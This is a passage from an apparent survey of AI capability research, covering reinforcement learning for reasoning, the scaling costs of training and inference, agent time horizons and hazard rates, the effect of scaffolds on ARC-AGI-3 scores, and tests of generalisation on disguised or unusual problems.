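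Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. For *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Its pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. The starting model failed every attempt at some kinds of puzzle that the trained model solved reliably, including one kind that was absent from its training. But on some mathematics benchmarks, pass@k at large k fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model was also one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, not a base model, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning can add to pretraining alone.

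Yiyou Sun and colleagues set up a more direct test later that year. They invented families of programming problems that the starting model never solved in many attempts, so all-or-nothing rewards gave it nothing to learn from. They first gave the model partial credit for passing some of the tests, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After a long period with almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model could also solve variants of the problems and new combinations of them, but it did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

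Partial credit works because a hard solution usually consists of steps that a model can learn separately. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@100 is 0.1%. If training on easier problems that each need only one of the steps raises its success rate on every step to 90%, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. It seems reasonable to call this a new skill even though the base model could sometimes do each step, much as we would for a student who learned each part of a proof before writing the whole thing.

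In late 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue explained much of the disagreement by training small models from scratch on artificial problems, which let them control what pretraining contained. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly too hard for the model and pretraining had taught it the basic skills they required. When pretraining had already covered the problems well, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. That would explain why Yang Yue and colleagues found no new skills on standard benchmarks, which resemble much of the text in pretraining, while others found new skills on unusual puzzles.

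*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to the question in Yue and colleagues' title, for training that uses a curriculum. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder, as in the five-step example. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and found that trained models beat their base model at every k up to 32. This is encouraging, but in the earlier experiments base models often overtook the trained models only at larger k.

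Experiments with small models don't settle what happens at the largest companies, which train for far longer on many more kinds of problem. But the simplest sceptical claim, that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base model, now looks wrong. A narrower claim is still consistent with the evidence: reinforcement learning can do this only with problems near the edge of the model's ability and a reward that gives credit for partial progress. Developers can arrange both more easily in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

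### From checkable tasks to other work

A model that learned to reason only about mathematics would not be close to AGI, so it matters whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model on two tasks. One was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, and the other was following directions through city streets. After training, they changed the rules. Jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10, but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model had to use "left" and "right" instead of compass directions.

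On the text version of the navigation task with changed rules, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from the accuracy lost under supervised fine-tuning. The gain in the card game was small, and each new task was a variant of the training task, much closer to it than an unfamiliar programming language would be. Chu and colleagues also found that the model needed some supervised fine-tuning first so that its answers had a format the reward program could read.

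In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined whether gains in mathematics carry over to less closely related tasks. They tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and instruction-following, and found that most models with strong mathematics scores had not improved much elsewhere. To find out why, they trained the same model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning it kept or improved its general abilities, but when it imitated worked solutions it often lost some of them. Training only on mathematics therefore does not have to make a model narrow, but the result does not show how much of the benefit outside mathematics came from better reasoning and how much came from avoiding the loss of existing abilities.

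Yin and colleagues separated the choice of training questions from the choice of reward, which earlier comparisons had mixed together. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,000 questions each. Some versions trained on competition mathematics and others on open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never given the correct answers. Every version trained with reinforcement learning used the same algorithm, PPO.

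| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024–2026 (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Imitating solutions to mathematics problems | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
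| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

*Scores in per cent. For Arena-Hard, the score is how often another language model preferred the answer to one from an early version of GPT-4.*

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 percentage points, although the training questions contained almost no programming. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. The checker's advantage was 0.6 points on MATH500 and 2.6 points on the harder AIME problems. On open-ended requests, however, training on mathematics with a checker left the model 15 points behind the chat version. Other experiments in the same study suggest that more checkable questions wouldn't have closed the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

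These results complicate the earlier conclusion that RLHF does little for reasoning. Yin and colleagues suggest that a modern reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's choices. Almost any sensible reward may also bring out abilities that Qwen3 already had. Five thousand mathematics questions can hardly have taught it to program, so its programming probably improved through better use of existing knowledge. On MATH500, Yin and colleagues found that the trained models had learned more than how to format their answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout.

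Results from Qwen models also call for caution because random rewards can raise their scores. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, and its score on MATH500 rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues then found that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH500 questions from their opening words, which suggests that its pretraining had included them. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Yin and colleagues used a newer Qwen model and included the 2026 AIME, which took place after the model's release, so memorised questions can't explain all of their gains. But the AIME gains are small, and training on mathematics with a checker made no difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

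Training on mathematics carries over to messy tasks to some extent, but further gains seem to need a reward model and the right kind of questions. Using a reward model brings back the weakness of RLHF, because the answers it scores highest can differ from the best ones. Yin and colleagues also measured success on open-ended requests by having another language model judge which answer was better. A persuasive but bad business plan could get high ratings from both the reward model and the judge, and nobody would discover the problem until a company had tried the plan.

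### How quickly the cost grows

Developers pay for reinforcement learning once, during training, but they pay for a longer chain of thought every time someone uses the model. In late 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared the gains from each kind of spending.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from OpenAI's graphs for o1. On AIME problems, using 100 times more computing power for inference (running the finished model) raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase added roughly 30 percentage points for inference and 16 for reinforcement learning. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning therefore takes about twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the computing power instead of 100. Ord's general rule is that multiplying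 the computing power for reinforcement learning by R brings about the same gain as multiplying the computing power for inference by the square root of R.

Later models fitted the rule. A graph OpenAI published with o3 showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not confirm that increase.

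Part of the explanation may be that chains of thought grow longer during training. If their length increases in proportion to the number of training steps, the total computing power needed grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing power allows only ten times as many steps. Rewards also carry little information. In pretraining the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may get a single mark of right or wrong for an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

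Early increases in reinforcement learning still added little to the total cost of training because it started so small. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that the company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point. Ord thought that other companies were not far behind and that there might be room for another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected most gains from this approach to come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every use.

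Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how far it will hold back progress. The 10,000-fold figure depends on slopes read from a few graphs, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. A better algorithm can change the slope. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale, a method called ScaleRL gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computing power. Ord estimated the slope for training at half the slope for inference, so if that result carried over to the largest models, it would roughly cancel the disadvantage he found.

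Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of extra thinking, so the gain on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord, though, that models usually do these harder tasks by making good use of longer outputs, so the developer or the customer still has to pay for the tokens.

That cost has been falling quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.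 Prices might fall more slowly for ordinary work than benchmarks suggest, because small distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and are less reliable elsewhere.

Evidence from the models of 2026 has not settled the disagreement. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't extend Ord's comparison. The ECI kept rising after GPT-5, but some of that progress may have come from the renewed gains in pretraining. The time models spend on a problem has certainly grown. In 2026 Brown put it at seconds for o1, minutes for o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current systems with scaffolds.

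## What tools and longer chains of steps add

A system that works on a problem for days writes a little, uses a tool, reads the result and writes some more, rather than producing one long chain of thought. Tools let a model look things up, calculate exactly and test its own work, but more steps also give it more chances to go wrong. How far this approach leads towards AGI depends on whether the benefits of tools outweigh the added errors, and on how much of the improvement comes from the model rather than the software around it.

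### The agent loop

Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a bakery's website charges customers the wrong total. The loop goes like this:

1. The model receives the request and a list of tools. It writes a call, such as a command to open the file that works out the total.
2. The scaffold recognises the call and runs the command.
3. The scaffold adds the result, here the contents of the file, to the text that the model has read so far.
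4. The model continues from that text. It might correct a line and then write a call that runs the website's tests.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call, or runs out of tokens.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout, so it has to keep anything it finds out about the website in the text or in a file it can reopen.

In spring 2023 two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, ran GPT-4 in a loop of this kind and had it write its own to-do list. Many people expected such programs to become effective agents, but a year later *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* called the results underwhelming and suggested that the models had trouble with planning and novelty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read records of failed attempts and found that agents based on a late-2023 version of GPT-4 tended to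 repeat actions that had already failed, while newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes. Even the newer agents struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

The agents of 2026 use the same loop, but developers now train models for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company trains its models to reason privately before each reply or tool call, and to keep that reasoning as the conversation continues. Models can also read much more at once. The standard version of GPT-4 took in about 8,000 tokens in 2023, while OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiments allowed 175,000. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

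Some scaffolds also run several copies of a model. In METR's Triframe, one copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions in parallel, and further copies compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

### How errors add up

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that agents fail at long tasks simply because they are unreliable. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a task needs 15 correct steps, it completes the task 0.95^15 = 46% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. An agent that improved this much might seem to have learned to plan, even if it was only making fewer mistakes at each step.

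Small improvements in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing about 14 steps in a row. At 99% that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 690. If Douglas and Bricken are right, long tasks don't require a new kind of reasoning, and anything that steadily reduces errors will keep extending what agents can do.

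The calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, but an agent that runs tests can notice a mistake and undo it. If the agent still makes mistakes on 5% of steps but corrects four out of five of them, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing a 15-step task rises from 46% to 86%.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. But an agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get many later steps wrong as a result. When mistakes cluster like this, fewer tasks fail than if the same number of mistakes were independent, because many of the mistakes occur in tasks that have already failed.

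### The half-life of an agent

Steps are hard to count, since opening a file and redesigning a database could each be one step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time that a skilled human needs. He supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each human-minute of a task. If that failure rate is h, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

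S(t) = e^(−ht)

This is the formula for radioactive decay. The 50% time horizon is the length at which S(t) = 0.5, which is ln(2)/h, and it acts as the agent's half-life. The 80% time horizon is −ln(0.8)/h. Dividing one by the other removes h:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The ratio is therefore the same for every agent. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

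METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to this prediction. The model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implied an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the approximate fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Humans' success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate implies 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of with each additional 1.5 hours. The gap between prediction and result is therefore larger than he reported.

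Claude Opus 4.5 fitted a constant failure rate even less well than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Part of the misfit may be noise, because METR had little data on tasks this long. But Kwa and colleagues had already found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts a factor of about three.

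Hamilton (2026) allowed the failure rate to change during a task. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the typical length. The failure rate stays constant through the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model's k was below 1. The leading models' values were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human value was about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, and that this is truer of humans than of AI agents.

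The result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its two horizons on the original tasks imply a k of about 0.48, partway to the human value, but Hamilton's fit gave it a k similar to other models'. He suspected that the discrepancy was noise.

A curve of this shape can also appear when the failure rate does not fall during any task. Suppose an agent handles 30% of tasks badly, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other 70% well, with a half-life of 10 hours. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is 26 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The tasks it handles badly lower its success rate at short lengths. At several hours, nearly all its successes come from the other tasks, so the agent appears to have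 become more reliable.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that it applies widely. METR fits its results with a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. Whenever the 80% horizon on such a curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks whose failure rates rise.

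Running the same task twice can help distinguish between these explanations. If the failure rate h is constant, the chance that two independent runs of a task of length t both succeed is e^(−2ht), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes should be rarer than one success on a task twice as long, and if it rises, they should be more common.

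Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. The newer data gave mixed results, and none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test is valid only if, among other things, short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Testing shortened versions of the same task would be more informative.

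The misfit is therefore good evidence that one failure rate does not describe an agent's performance on all tasks, but weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work. The shape of the curve matters most for jobs that need high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, its 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes with a constant failure rate and 16 seconds on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord notes that METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, although both fit the existing data about equally well. Forecasters therefore can't use agents' 50% horizons to set a firm date for when agents will do such jobs unsupervised.

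### What a scaffold can supply

A scaffold can make an unreliable model much more useful if it can check the model's guesses. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried this on ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. When GPT-4o answered directly, it solved 5% or 9% of the puzzles, depending on the puzzle set. Greenblatt had the model write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and ordinary software checked whether each program reproduced the example pairs. This system scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

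The method turns a high pass@k into correct answers. If GPT-4o writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, it has an 87% chance of writing at least one in 2,048, and testing the programs on the example pairs helps identify it. ARC Prize objected that accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. It also said that brute-force search without AI could solve at least half of the puzzles. GPT-4o wrote the candidate programs, but Greenblatt chose to use a search and designed it.

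More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant difference between those two scaffolds, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's own. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simplest scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed the result. A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, had argued that much of the recent improvement in real-world work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed this because METR used its own scaffold, which was almost certainly worse. METR adds that people often check on these agents and steer them in ordinary use, which its tests don't allow.

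The scaffold made an enormous difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that differ in what the model can carry from one turn to the next:

- The Standard harness keeps the observations and the model's visible replies as plain text, but discards its private reasoning after each move. When the text grows too long, the harness drops the oldest turns. The model can preserve information by repeating it as notes in its replies.
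- The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning, using OpenAI's own system for doing so, and replaces old turns with summaries.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and costs at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much it reasons privately.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
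| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

*Costs to the nearest thousand dollars.*

Astra scored 34 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, Astra worked things out in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

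TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction. With these changes, the model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

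In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested which part of the Provider Adapter matters. On four games, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 43% of the gap. Adding the Standard harness's instruction to take notes raised this to 86%, and adding the saved reasoning instead closed the whole gap. Good notes may therefore replace much of the saved reasoning, though each figure comes from a single run per game.

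Lencevicius also ran a simpler test, in which an agent needed a fact from early in a task after the software had dropped that part of the text. gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, succeeded every time when it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time when it couldn't, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This could explain why the scaffold mattered so much more on ARC-AGI-3 than in METR's tests. A programming agent can reopen a file, but an agent's conclusions about a game may exist only in its earlier reasoning.

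### Who gets the credit

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues that much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools rather than larger models. He made this argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Symbolic tools follow explicit rules, as a calculator does, and Marcus includes code interpreters, verification software and harnesses. He sees their contribution as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines such tools with neural networks. He expects this approach to work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check the results, so he thinks METR's chart provides little evidence about progress towards general intelligence.

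Some evidence from ARC-AGI-3 supports him. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers designed after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores achieved with such harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because they partly reflect the designers' intelligence and do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

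The main argument against Marcus is that deciding how to use tools and correcting mistakes in their use is itself reasoning. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the model still has to decide what to calculate, write the program, notice when the result makes no sense and try something else. Greenblatt did part of this work for GPT-4o by designing the search. Astra did much more of it alone when ARC Prize tested it in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to handle navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

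Marcus's contrast between tools and larger models also leaves out training. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at using a tool without changing the tool or the model's size. Training can also move a technique from the scaffold into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain of thought began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later trained o1 to use it.

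Researchers could investigate this dispute by running an old and a new model with and without the same tools. If the old model with 2026 tools nearly matched the new one, Marcus would be right that most of the gain came from the tools. If the tools helped the old model slightly and the new one much more, the improvement would lie in how well the new model used them. It may not be possible to separate the two contributions fully, however. If tools raise the old model's score from 10% to 15% and the new model's from 20% to 70%, most of the gain from 10% to 70% requires both the new model and the tools.

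The available comparisons favour Marcus's opponents on the tasks researchers have measured. METR's time horizons rose even though METR tested most models with simple scaffolds, and Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness, which provides no tools. ARC Prize cannot rule out that a model uses its own tools on the company's servers, so the second comparison may not exclude tools entirely.

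Neither result addresses Marcus's point about work that software can't check, because programs can score all of METR's tasks and the ARC games have fixed rules. He suspected that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs. Large gains on jobs whose results only a person can judge would be strong evidence against his view, while continued rapid progress in mathematics and programming with little improvement elsewhere would support it.

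## How models do on problems unlike their training data

A high score is weak evidence of general reasoning if it depends on having seen similar problems before. Researchers check for this mainly by changing the surface details of a known problem while keeping its structure, or by inventing a kind of problem that no training text contains. In 2026, unsolved mathematics problems became a further check, since training data can't include a proof that nobody has found.

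For the first check, the baker's rolls could become candles and the 7 trays 9 crates. A model that knows the method should do as well as before, while a model that matched the question to a stored exercise should do worse. Several things can spoil the comparison:

- The training data may include the test or something very close to it, which researchers call contamination. This inflates the score on the original problem and, once researchers have published the altered version, on that too.
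- The altered problem may be ambiguous, or harder for people as well, so a lower score need not mean that the model lacks the method.
- The full answer may be longer than the model is able or allowed to write.

### Familiar problems in disguise

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which the solver writes a list of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. The solver moves one block at a time and may only pick up a block with nothing on top. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different words. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block with nothing on top becomes an object that has "province". A plan that solves one version also solves the other once the words are swapped.

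*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 of these problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When random strings of letters replaced the misleading words, it solved 37.3%. It solved only about 24% of plain problems that needed at least 20 moves.

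A conventional planning program solves every problem in both versions, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. By that standard, o1-preview still depended heavily on familiar words. But people would also find the disguised version harder, and a model that only matched patterns should have scored close to zero on it, as the older models did. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the test with newer models and a wider range of planning problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many of the undisguised problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 still did worse when the researchers scrambled the names, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

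Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), a team at Apple, applied the same idea to school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Many small models lost several percentage points, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original questions and the new ones. A change of a few points on 100 questions is weak evidence, because chance alone will often move the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95% by 2 points in either direction.

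Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted five. On questions like this, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and more than 65 for the weakest model.

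Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The wording of the problem gives some reason to doubt this, because school problems rarely include a number that the pupil should ignore, and a pupil might subtract the five kiwis too. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how many would. It does show that models relied on the convention that every number in a school problem should be used, which is a weakness on tasks from outside a textbook. It also shows that the first reasoning model relied on this convention less than GPT-4o did.

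### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

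Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Marcus and other critics took the results as strong evidence against the whole approach.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude and later described as partly a joke. He argued that the models had run out of room for their answers, and that they could write a short program to generate all the moves. He also pointed out that the test's river-crossing puzzles have no solution when there are six or more pairs of travellers and the boat holds three. The Apple team had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those puzzles.

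The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but output limits explain less. If each move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191), and the models had already failed at around 8 to 10 disks. Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models easily solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

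Small errors adding up could explain much of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move right 99.93% of the time has only about an even chance of writing 1,023 correct moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that a weak model could complete the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software prompted several copies of the model for one move at a time and chose each move by vote. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the result is evidence about reliability, not planning.

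One result in the Apple study is harder to explain by the length of the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write around 100 correct moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but it went wrong after about four moves of a river crossing that needs only 11. Familiarity probably played a part, since many programming courses include solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, while river crossings of that size are rare. The river crossing may also be harder move by move, because the player has to check who is left with whom on each bank.

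### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

Tests in esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, show whether a model's programming skill extends to languages it has rarely seen. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as commands. These languages can express the same calculations as Python, but the training data contains thousands of times more Python code.

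*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on programming problems in five esoteric languages. Leading models that scored 85% to 95% on standard programming tests solved between 0% and 11% of comparable problems in these languages, and none beyond the easiest level. Adding worked examples to the prompt or letting the models criticise their own attempts made little difference. Agents that could run their programs and see the results did better.

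The gap is far too large to be noise, but it has several possible causes. Most esoteric languages are deliberately awkward, and experienced programmers make many mistakes in them too. Adding two numbers can take a long string of symbols that must all be correct, so reliability matters here as it does in the Tower of Hanoi. A fairer comparison would give human programmers the same manual and tools and record how quickly they and the models improved, which would measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

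### Three generations of ARC puzzles

The ARC tests come closer to that comparison, because their designers check that ordinary people can solve them without special knowledge. ARC-AGI-1 consists of the coloured-grid puzzles that Greenblatt gave GPT-4o, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but often combines several rules or makes one rule depend on another. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player also has to find out what counts as winning.

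| Test | Human results | Early AI results | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | average of about 60%; at least two people solved every puzzle | o3: about 3% (2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: about 85% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | people can solve every game | best model: 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) |

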